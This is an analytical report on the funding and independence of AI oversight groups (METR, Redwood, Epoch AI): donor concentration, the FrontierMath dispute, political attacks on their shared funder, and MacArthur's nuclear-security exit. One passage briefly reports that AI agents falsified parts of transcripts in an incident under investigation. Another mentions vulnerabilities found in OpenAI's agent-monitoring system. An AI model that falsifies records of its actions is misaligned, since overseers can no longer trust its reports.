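METR's access gives it confidential information, so it restricts what its staff say about AI companies. An excerpt in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on a company on the basis of nonpublic information. They may discuss specific points, such as a missing part of a company's safety policy. Except in official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that some of the best-informed people outside the companies must be unusually careful about what they say in public.

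Redwood is clearly more exposed than METR to the loss of its largest donor. METR would probably survive losing any one donor on its list, unless that donor is much larger than the list suggests. Losing access to companies' most advanced systems would damage both organizations' oversight work. For METR, it would be a greater threat than losing a donor, since assessing those systems is much of what its donors pay for.

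The two groups are also more closely connected than their accounts suggest. Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy, where she had worked on AI safety grants. In METR's version of the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a Redwood staff member who was contracting with METR. He is now also on METR's staff list, which may reflect the contract or a change of job.

Such moves let the few people who can do this work go where it is most useful. If Redwood lost its funding, METR might hire some of its researchers, which would preserve their knowledge even if Redwood closed. But a small group of people who have worked together may also share assumptions. A report with two nonprofits' names on it is weaker evidence of independent agreement when the same three people wrote it and two of them have worked with both METR and another organization in the same funding network.

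### Did the donors or OpenAI limit the inquiry more?

OpenAI's control over access constrained the Hugging Face investigation more than donors did. OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, chose the first transcripts and could remove nonpublic information from the text. In their account, the investigators describe no similar intervention by a donor.

The three visits also come close to an experiment, because the donors and the investigators stayed the same between 31 July and 16 August while OpenAI released more evidence. The report changed a great deal. The investigators could not connect most messages with the agents that wrote them, or work out the order of events, until the third visit, when they also learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The extra time, which OpenAI also granted, helped too.

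More money could have paid for a larger team, which could have read more of the transcripts itself and relied less on Sol. That team still could not have read transcripts that OpenAI had not released, or investigated how the model's training had produced the behavior.

This comparison may understate the donors' influence, because they had acted long before the investigation began. They had funded organizations where people could develop the necessary skills without joining an AI company, and OpenAI could invite only outsiders who already had those skills. A donor's preferences could have affected which experts those organizations hired, and an account of six days at OpenAI would not show this. The case also does not show what would happen if a Redwood researcher investigated Anthropic, where the main donors' financial interest would be relevant.

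OpenAI seems not to have punished the investigators for what they published. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. This was much longer than the six days in the summer, although the task was different. OpenAI could still have refused them access.

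The investigation could probably have gone ahead if Coefficient Giving had stopped funding Redwood in July, since METR already had a contract with Greenblatt and the money to employ him. But METR could not have used its $71 million to replace OpenAI's invitation if OpenAI had withdrawn it.

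## Epoch AI: one main donor and paid work for AI companies

Epoch AI gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving, and it also does paid work for AI companies, which METR refuses to do. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, founded it with six colleagues in 2022 to collect data on how AI is developing. It now builds benchmarks, tests new models, and tracks AI models, chips and data centers.

Epoch can do most of this work without the companies' permission. It estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, and it can test any publicly available model. Its Capabilities Index combines a model's results on at least four benchmarks into one score, which is useful because a single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones get almost everything right.

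Governments and journalists use these figures because, without Epoch, almost no one but AI developers would have them. Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, and the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the Financial Times cited its work. Its staff also briefed members of Congress and British officials. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, and this neutrality is clearly a large part of its value. One Washington researcher told Epoch that "all camps" trusted it, though Epoch chose which testimonials to print.

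Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also uses its research. Muehlhauser told Epoch that Coefficient Giving often takes estimates from Epoch's reports when working out how soon advanced AI might arrive, a question its grant strategy depends on. This gives the donor a reason to want accurate figures.

### How much comes from Coefficient Giving

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. In mid-November 2026 the list added up as follows.

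| Donor | Listed gifts since June 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| SFF | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

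Epoch AI's effective number of funders is about 1.1. Concentration has increased since early 2025, when Open Philanthropy's share was about 91% on Epoch AI's *Our Funding* list.

Nearly half of what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch came from a single $22.7 million gift in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million it has recommended for Epoch over three years, so the gift is probably the first of three annual payments. Two more gifts of that size would raise Coefficient Giving's share to about 98% if nobody else gave anything.

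The list leaves out smaller donations and the amount of a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences. These omissions probably matter little, because even if the missing money came to $1 million, Coefficient Giving's share would only fall to 94%.

Contract income is a bigger omission. Epoch names its clients but not what they paid, so readers can calculate its dependence on donors but not on AI companies. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025. The listed gifts for that year come to just under $10 million, which leaves about $350,000 for the Schmidt grant, all small donations and 13 commissioned projects. That seems very little for so many projects, so the two totals may count multi-year grants differently. If both are taken at face value, Coefficient Giving provided about 83% of all Epoch's income in 2025.

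Tax records don't settle the matter, because Epoch operated under another charity until early 2025. Its own return for 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows revenue of only $180,010.

As of January 2026, two of Epoch's four board members, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, had worked at Open Philanthropy, which provides almost all of Epoch's donations. Davidson had also advised Epoch at its launch while he worked at Open Philanthropy, as Epoch announced at the time.

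### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the main terms:

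- OpenAI owned the problems and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for that last permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before presenting its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

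On 18 January 2025 an Epoch contractor objected in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to send the problems by email or put them into online editing tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the post's claim that more than 60 of these mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role. One commenter said that some would not have taken part if they had known. Several people in the discussion worried that contributors who had meant to help the public notice dangerous progress had instead given an AI company a valuable target to aim for.

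Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It later conceded in a statement that the contract would have let it tell all of them, so OpenAI's secrecy explains only part of what went wrong.

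Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters wanted the agreement in writing, but one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI was following it, written or not. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it would have an advantage, because a company that holds the answers can test many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score.

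By a rough calculation, if ten versions of a model each solve 20% of a 250-problem test on average, the best of the ten will typically score about 24% through luck alone. That is enough to distort a close comparison between companies, but it could not turn 2% into 25%. Deliberate tuning over many rounds could raise a score further. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development.

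Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on the holdout set. That set was still unfinished, although Besiroglu's apology had read as if it already existed. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this test would not be independent enough. He called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, whereas OpenAI would own the holdout questions and be able to read them. His objection was reasonable, because a company with good mathematicians can work out some of the answers itself.

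Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that the AI critic Gary Marcus had used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3. One commenter on LessWrong didn't mind OpenAI's payment or its access to the solutions, but objected that Epoch had concealed them. Another thought the benchmark was still worth having because it informed the public about AI's progress. But readers who didn't know about the arrangement could not judge how much to discount the result.

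### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them.

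This promise came too late to cover Tier 4, a harder set of problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. Epoch did hold back a larger share of that set, 20 of 50 problems compared with 50 of 300 in the original commission. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now discloses, near the top, OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch launched in July 2026, follows the new rules. It consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed answers. Epoch owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, so in practice it was still the only company that could check its models' answers as often as it liked. Its competitors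 could have bought the same access, which they could not do with the original benchmark.

### Paid work and the tests for accepting it

Epoch has continued to work for the companies whose models it measures. The table includes work from before and after the dispute.

| Client | Paid work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath and Tier 4; an audit of FrontierMath's data (2026); access to the Open Problems verifiers (2026) |
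| Google DeepMind | A report on AI in 2030; a paper on comparing models across benchmarks; tests of Gemini Deep Think's mathematics (2025); tests of its "AI co-mathematician" (2026) |
| xAI | Tests of Grok 4's mathematics (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch asks six questions before it accepts a client:

1. Will the client make important decisions about AI?
2. Will the project improve Epoch's own understanding of AI?
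3. Will Epoch publish the results?
4. Will Epoch have full editorial independence over anything publishable?
5. Can it learn from the client?
6. Is the price at least as high as an industry consultant's?

The question about editorial independence was added after June 2025, when Sevilla listed only the other five. The question about price keeps donors from unintentionally subsidizing AI companies, a risk for a group with so much donated money.

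Epoch weighs these questions but doesn't require every contract to satisfy them, and it exempts some sensitive government work from publication. The original FrontierMath contract might well have satisfied all six, because Epoch was free to publish any results. The problems with that contract were secrecy and ownership, which Epoch now covers with separate promises.

A client can also choose the subject of a report, even when Epoch has editorial independence. Google DeepMind paid for a report on whether AI companies could keep increasing computing power, electricity and data until 2030, and Epoch concluded that they could probably overcome the obstacles to each. This conclusion suits a company that is spending heavily on data centers. It may still be correct, but a client with no stake in AI might have paid Epoch to study a different question.

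Company-funded research has also helped Epoch's public work. The paper on comparing models, written with Google DeepMind researchers, helped Epoch create its Capabilities Index. Google gained no obvious advantage from this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an analysis from that month whose title also says that Astra did not lead on software engineering. OpenAI was paying Epoch for work that year, so this is mild evidence that Epoch will publish unwelcome results about a client. However, a flattering error would have been easy to catch, since anyone can run the public model on the same kinds of tests.

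### Donor money or company money

If Coefficient Giving continues to pay about $22.7 million a year, Epoch would need another $22.7 million a year from other sources to reduce its main donor's share to half. That is more than four times Epoch's total spending in 2025. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supplied it in equal parts, the effective number of funders would rise from 1.1 to 3.0, but half of Epoch's income would then come from companies whose models it measures. This measure of how many independent funders Epoch has doesn't account for what each funder wants.

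Epoch's current company contracts are too small to offer much protection against losing Coefficient Giving's funding, but even a small contract can do lasting damage to trust. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that FrontierMath had cost $400,000 to $2 million, which would be 3% to 14% of the gifts Epoch had listed by early 2025. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, so the guess is probably too high. The FrontierMath contract created a conflict of interest that Epoch still has to disclose almost two years later.

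Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving threatens its budget more than its findings. Coefficient Giving could force Epoch to shrink drastically by withdrawing its funding, but it has little reason to care whether a particular model scores 25% or 35%, although its main donors' interest in Anthropic is a partial exception. Paid work for OpenAI is a greater risk to the findings because OpenAI cares a great deal about its models' scores, even though it could not close Epoch by canceling a contract. An evaluator that sells tests to the companies it ranks gains a little financial security but puts its findings at risk, unless the law requires the companies to pay regardless of the result.

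There is still a case for doing some work for AI companies. Epoch tried other funders before OpenAI, so without the contract the benchmark might have been smaller or never built. Researchers can also learn from a company's questions what they have overlooked, and Sevilla says that profits from contracts help pay for public data. The case is strongest for projects where the company gets nothing its competitors cannot buy and has no special access to the answers.

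Epoch also has clients outside the AI industry, including the European AI Office, the British government, the electricity research group EPRI and the investment firm Bridgewater. These clients mostly need accurate forecasts, whether or not the results make a particular AI company look good. More money from them would reduce Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving without increasing its dependence on OpenAI or Google. However, investors may want Epoch to keep their reports private, and those reports would not contribute to public oversight.

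### AI shares in the reserves

Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares would rise in the situations where its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, Epoch will need more staff and computing power just as both become expensive, and the gains would help pay for them.

Epoch does not publish the size of these holdings or the companies' names. They give Epoch a small financial interest in good news about the industry, which readers of its forecasts should know about. Its runway also depends on their market value. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million in reserves, a quarter of it in AI and chip shares. It spends $1 million a month and receives $500,000, so it draws the other $500,000 from its reserves.

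| What happens | Reserves | Monthly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $500,000 | 40 months |
| The shares lose half their value | $17.5 million | $500,000 | 35 months |
| Income falls by half | $20 million | $750,000 | 27 months |
| Both | $17.5 million | $750,000 | 23 months |

The fall in share prices means this group's reserves run out five months sooner, which it could survive. Losing income does more harm, and Epoch could easily face both at once because its main donor's assets also fall with technology shares, as they did in 2022. Coefficient Giving's three-year commitment should protect Epoch from a short slump if the remaining payments arrive on schedule. But relying on this donor already makes Epoch's finances more exposed to AI booms and crashes, and the shares increase that exposure. Safer investments would give it more time to find other donors after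 a crash.

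## Political attacks on a shared funder

Coefficient Giving is the main donor to both Epoch, which measures AI progress, and Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems. Because the two do different work, a mistake by one is no reason to distrust the other, but a critic who discredits their main donor can cast doubt on both without reading their reports.

Suppose three groups each report that a new model could help someone build a weapon. If each has a 10% chance of an honest, independent mistake, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. Now suppose a critic persuades readers that any given donor has a 20% chance of having pushed its grantees toward a false conclusion. With three separate donors, the chance that all three reports are wrong rises to about 2%. With one shared donor, it rises to about 20%, and more reports from that donor's grantees would hardly lower it. In both cases,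 each report on its own has a 28% chance of being wrong. Readers therefore have good reason to count three reports with a shared donor as closer to one, but the shared donor does not show that any of them is false.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical experts for policy jobs. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that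 the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules on present harms. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship program and provided almost $3 million for its first class, but he said he had run it independently. Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their host offices choose the work, and refused donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

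These rules protect fellows from instructions, but a donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to AI can achieve that just by funding more people who know about AI. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the program a conflict of interest. He described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers, which overstates the case, although Moskovitz still personally owned his Anthropic shares in 2023.

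Zwetsloot wanted Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024, summarized in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers, including $11.8 million (39%) from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds for other people, so their names don't identify the original donors. In principle, Moskovitz and Tuna could have given between 39% and 86% of the total.

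### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's October executive order on AI, especially for its fourth section. That section required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risk and related technology.

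The fullest official version of the accusation is a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and he sat on Horizon's board and was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks earlier. This overlap is strong evidence of RAND's influence, but not evidence that Open Philanthropy chose the recommendations.

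Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; most of its money came from a Facebook fortune. He gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone who had worked on the order and anyone at RAND who had been paid by another organization since January 2021. As the senior minority-party member of the committee, he could request these records but could not subpoena them on his own.

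Cruz had already asked four agencies about donor-paid staff. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he named Moskovitz as a funder of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He objected that agencies did not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office. This complaint is stronger than the one about the "charitable arm", because voters could not easily find out who was paying the people who wrote AI policy.

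President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The Republican Party had promised this in its platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation, so the controversy over RAND's donor was probably not decisive.

### The letter to the standards institute

The most effective criticism of 2023 may have come from members of both parties on the House Science Committee, and it did not depend on donors. On 14 December, they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. They worried about invalid evaluation methods and research that companies kept secret. They called findings in the field "often self-referential" and said researchers did not revise their work enough in response to expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency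 in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award grants.

NIST could answer this by checking the research, which it would have had to do no matter who paid for it. The letter also weakens the claim that committees had been captured, since an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow was working for the House Science Committee that autumn.

Ten weeks later, two of the six lawmakers who led the letter requested an additional $10 million for the new institute, and a third joined them, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens' office. A fourth, Valerie Foushee, still had doubts about the institute's scope at a later hearing. NIST's director testified at that hearing that the institute was running on $6 million, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’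 workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. The letter does not seem to have caused the institute's shortage of money.

### The "Anthropic Network"

Critics first accused the donors of spreading fear and later accused them of doing it for profit. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that people should discount AI risk researchers' warnings because the researchers were paid to give them. In October 2025, David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt startups.

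The following April, the Washington Examiner applied this argument to CSET. Matheny had brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House, where he helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China that Anthropic later supported. According to records in the newspaper's article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers covered the cost, not Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also made its first grant to CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

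The most widely seen attack came on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Bass (2026), a Substack author, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR could not judge Anthropic honestly because the wealth of METR's funders depended on Anthropic shares, and that the same money paid for journalism that made people afraid of AI. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's claims, the post drew nearly 5 million views.

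The argument is weakest on METR. Bass wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its list of supporters does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. His theory is also very hard to test, because an alarming METR report would count as promoting fear and a reassuring one as protecting the shares. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had chosen METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face attack that summer, which would be an odd choice if they were part of an Anthropic front.

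Bass was right that the shares had become far more valuable, but his figure of more than $7.7 billion seems to treat an upper limit as an estimate. Protos reports that Forbes had put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If the stake is near that limit and the couple's other assets have not changed, it has grown from about 2% of their combined personal and foundation wealth to more than a quarter. Moskovitz replied that the foundation held all the shares and that they brought "no personal benefit", though the foundation's budget would still depend much more on Anthropic than before. Berger had told Smith in August that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

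Other publications made similar connections. Three days after Bass's post, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) described organizations that warn about AI as backed by the company's allies. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, went further, alleging a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down. It included METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack in this effort. Its evidence against a leader of one nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, included his Effective Altruism Forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a former job at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Such links may well show that people know each other and share opinions, but they don't show that anyone planned the campaign, much less that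 the Hugging Face report is wrong.

A funder's critics can also use grants that have nothing to do with AI. In early 2026, Fox News criticized Coefficient Giving for about $130 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform, including $3.3 million for Color of Change, which has campaigned to defund the police. Fox also mentioned a $24,000 grant to a group that wants to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Coefficient Giving replied that it had stopped making these grants in 2021. It added that it had also given $612,000 to the American Conservative Union, and that Trump had signed one of the reforms enacted during those years. A Republican official who reads about the grants may trust an AI evaluator with the same funder less, even though the evaluator had no part in them. Moskovitz had cited a similar controversy when he explained his withdrawal from some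 areas in 2024.

### Subpoenas about donors

In 2025, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring plan to investigate its critics' funding. It subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the plan, including the advocacy group Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog, and asked who funded them and whether they had ties to Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism, and both groups denied that he funded them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

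The question about Musk was reasonable, since he was OpenAI's opponent in court and Encode had filed a brief in the case. The demand for messages about a state bill is harder to justify. A search for indirect funders also has no obvious end. The Stanford Review lists SFF and the Future of Life Institute among Encode's supporters, and Musk had paid for the institute's first research program in 2015. A hostile lawyer could use that connection to portray Encode as a front for Musk, though it doesn't make Encode one. Small nonprofits have to spend money on lawyers to answer such demands even when they have nothing to hide.

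### Hidden donors on both sides

Some groups on the safety side have made themselves easier to attack by not naming their donors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to political action committees, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The public may not distinguish a campaign group like Public First Action from an evaluator. Groups closer to the industry and the Trump administration also hid their donors, although Transformer found that only Public First Action was passing money from undisclosed donors to these committees.

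The industry has also spent heavily on the other side of the argument. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and their firm, which invests in OpenAI, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. Anyone who dismisses METR because of its donors should be at least as skeptical of Leading the Future. But there is no sign that the industry paid Bass or Politico, so this money does not discredit them.

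Disclosing funding answers a charge of secrecy, but it can also give critics evidence of dependence. Cruz's letter cites Open Philanthropy's own grants database for its payments to RAND. The funder was not hiding them, and a more secretive donor would have left him with less evidence. Any critic can calculate from Epoch's list that 95.6% of its listed donations come from Coefficient Giving. METR names its supporters without giving amounts, so readers of Bass's post could not easily check how much of METR's money came from people with a stake in Anthropic. Publishing the amounts would help METR if its funding is as varied as the list suggests, although money from pooled funds would still be hard to trace.

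### Has an attack cost an evaluator anything?

There is no documented case in which an oversight body lost a grant, a contract or access to a company because of an attack on a donor. METR published further reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026, after Bass's post. It had announced its $71 million in commitments before the post, so its next fundraising will be a better test of whether the post affected its funding. Some losses may have gone unreported, because an agency that decides not to hire a controversial nonprofit has no reason to announce it.

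Bass's call for a congressional investigation does not seem to have led to one. In 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, investigated another AI nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, but over its federal grants, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. A group that replaces a controversial donor with government money may therefore still face political attacks.

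A tax investigation could do more damage. In September 2026, two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate tax-exempt groups that opposed data centers and that the chairmen linked to Chinese interests. They wanted to know whether donor-advised funds had concealed foreign money, and one of them said violators should lose their tax-exempt status, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). Their letter was not aimed at Coefficient Giving. But if the IRS opened a similar investigation into Good Ventures, and the foundation paused its grants while its lawyers responded, many AI safety groups could lose their largest source of income at the same time, even if the IRS found nothing wrong.

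## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security: a main funder leaves a small field

No main funder of AI oversight has yet left the field entirely, so the closest precedent comes from nuclear security. For about 40 years, the American MacArthur Foundation funded think tanks, university centers and advocacy groups that try to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. It made its last payments to them at the end of 2023.

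In nuclear security, as in AI oversight, a few experts outside government do work that benefits nearly everyone but that they cannot charge the public for. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings with the plan for securing loose nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. He names MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York as the main backers of such work, with the Ploughshares Fund as a third large donor. The experts also needed cooperation from the people they were checking. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, the foundation once paid for Western scientists to board a Soviet vessel, but they could do so only because the Soviet side agreed.

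### MacArthur's share of the money

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates that private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, of which about $15 million, or 32%, came from MacArthur. Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor association that supplies data for a map of the field's grants. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's grants at around $20 million a year from 2015, which would bring its share to roughly 40%. By either estimate, MacArthur was less dominant than Coefficient Giving is in AI safety. But Toma found that MacArthur supported a number of organizations with few other major donors, and these probably depended on it far more than the field as a whole did.

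Yearly totals also varied widely around the average. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes figures from the same map: $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. The total fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, before MacArthur had told anyone it was leaving. Data for the latest years may have been incomplete when the question was written, and a few large multi-year grants could explain the 2018 peak. Still, anyone who compares 2018 with a later year risks blaming MacArthur's exit for a fall that mostly came before it.

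### Why good work did not keep the funder

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", which were time-limited programs meant to produce very large changes. It wanted governments to agree by 2030 to stop producing the uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate their stocks. By June 2020 it had given $100.8 million to 88 organizations through this program.

MacArthur hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to assess the results. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that grantees had supplied governments with credible policy ideas, kept diplomatic channels open and contributed to a few concrete decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But the United States had withdrawn from several agreements, and the treaty system was weaker than when the program began. The team saw no "clear line of sight"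 from the grantees' gains to MacArthur's goal. The report's conclusions did not recommend abandoning the subject, and they suggested that fixing weaknesses in the strategy could increase progress.

At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to stop all nuclear grantmaking earlier than planned. The foundation notes that the assessment was one of several inputs to that decision, so other considerations may have mattered more. In *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, written for MacArthur in early 2021, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater said that the foundation's grantees were having "a deep and critical impact" but that the program could reach its goals only under the right political conditions.

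Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association disputed the timetable in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. He said people had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s, and that it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five to ten years. He was probably right, and MacArthur had set the deadline itself. An AI evaluator could lose a funder in the same way. Even if its tests were accurate and widely read, a funder that hoped they would lead to regulation could leave because no legislature acted.

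### Three years of notice and final grants

MacArthur withdrew from the field over more than three years. The dates below come from Inside Philanthropy and from Kalionzes and Schlater's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

| Date | Step | Time since grantees heard |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Email to grantees | 0 |
| June 2022 | Last grant decisions | 16 months |
| End of 2023 | Last payments | 34 months |
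| Mid-2024 | Last projects end | About 40 months |

MacArthur set aside about $30 million for its capstone program in this period, or about $10 million a year, so its annual giving fell by a third to a half even before it left. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), also by ORS Impact, ten core organizations shared $12.8 million in flexible support. Another $12.9 million went to bringing new people into the field, to research challenging the theory that nuclear weapons keep the peace by deterring attack, and to work on the security risks of using nuclear power to fight climate change.

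MacArthur was therefore still shaping the field's agenda as it left. The climate work could have attracted climate donors, but ORS Impact found that many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power. General support would have been better for a group that mainly needed time to find other donors.

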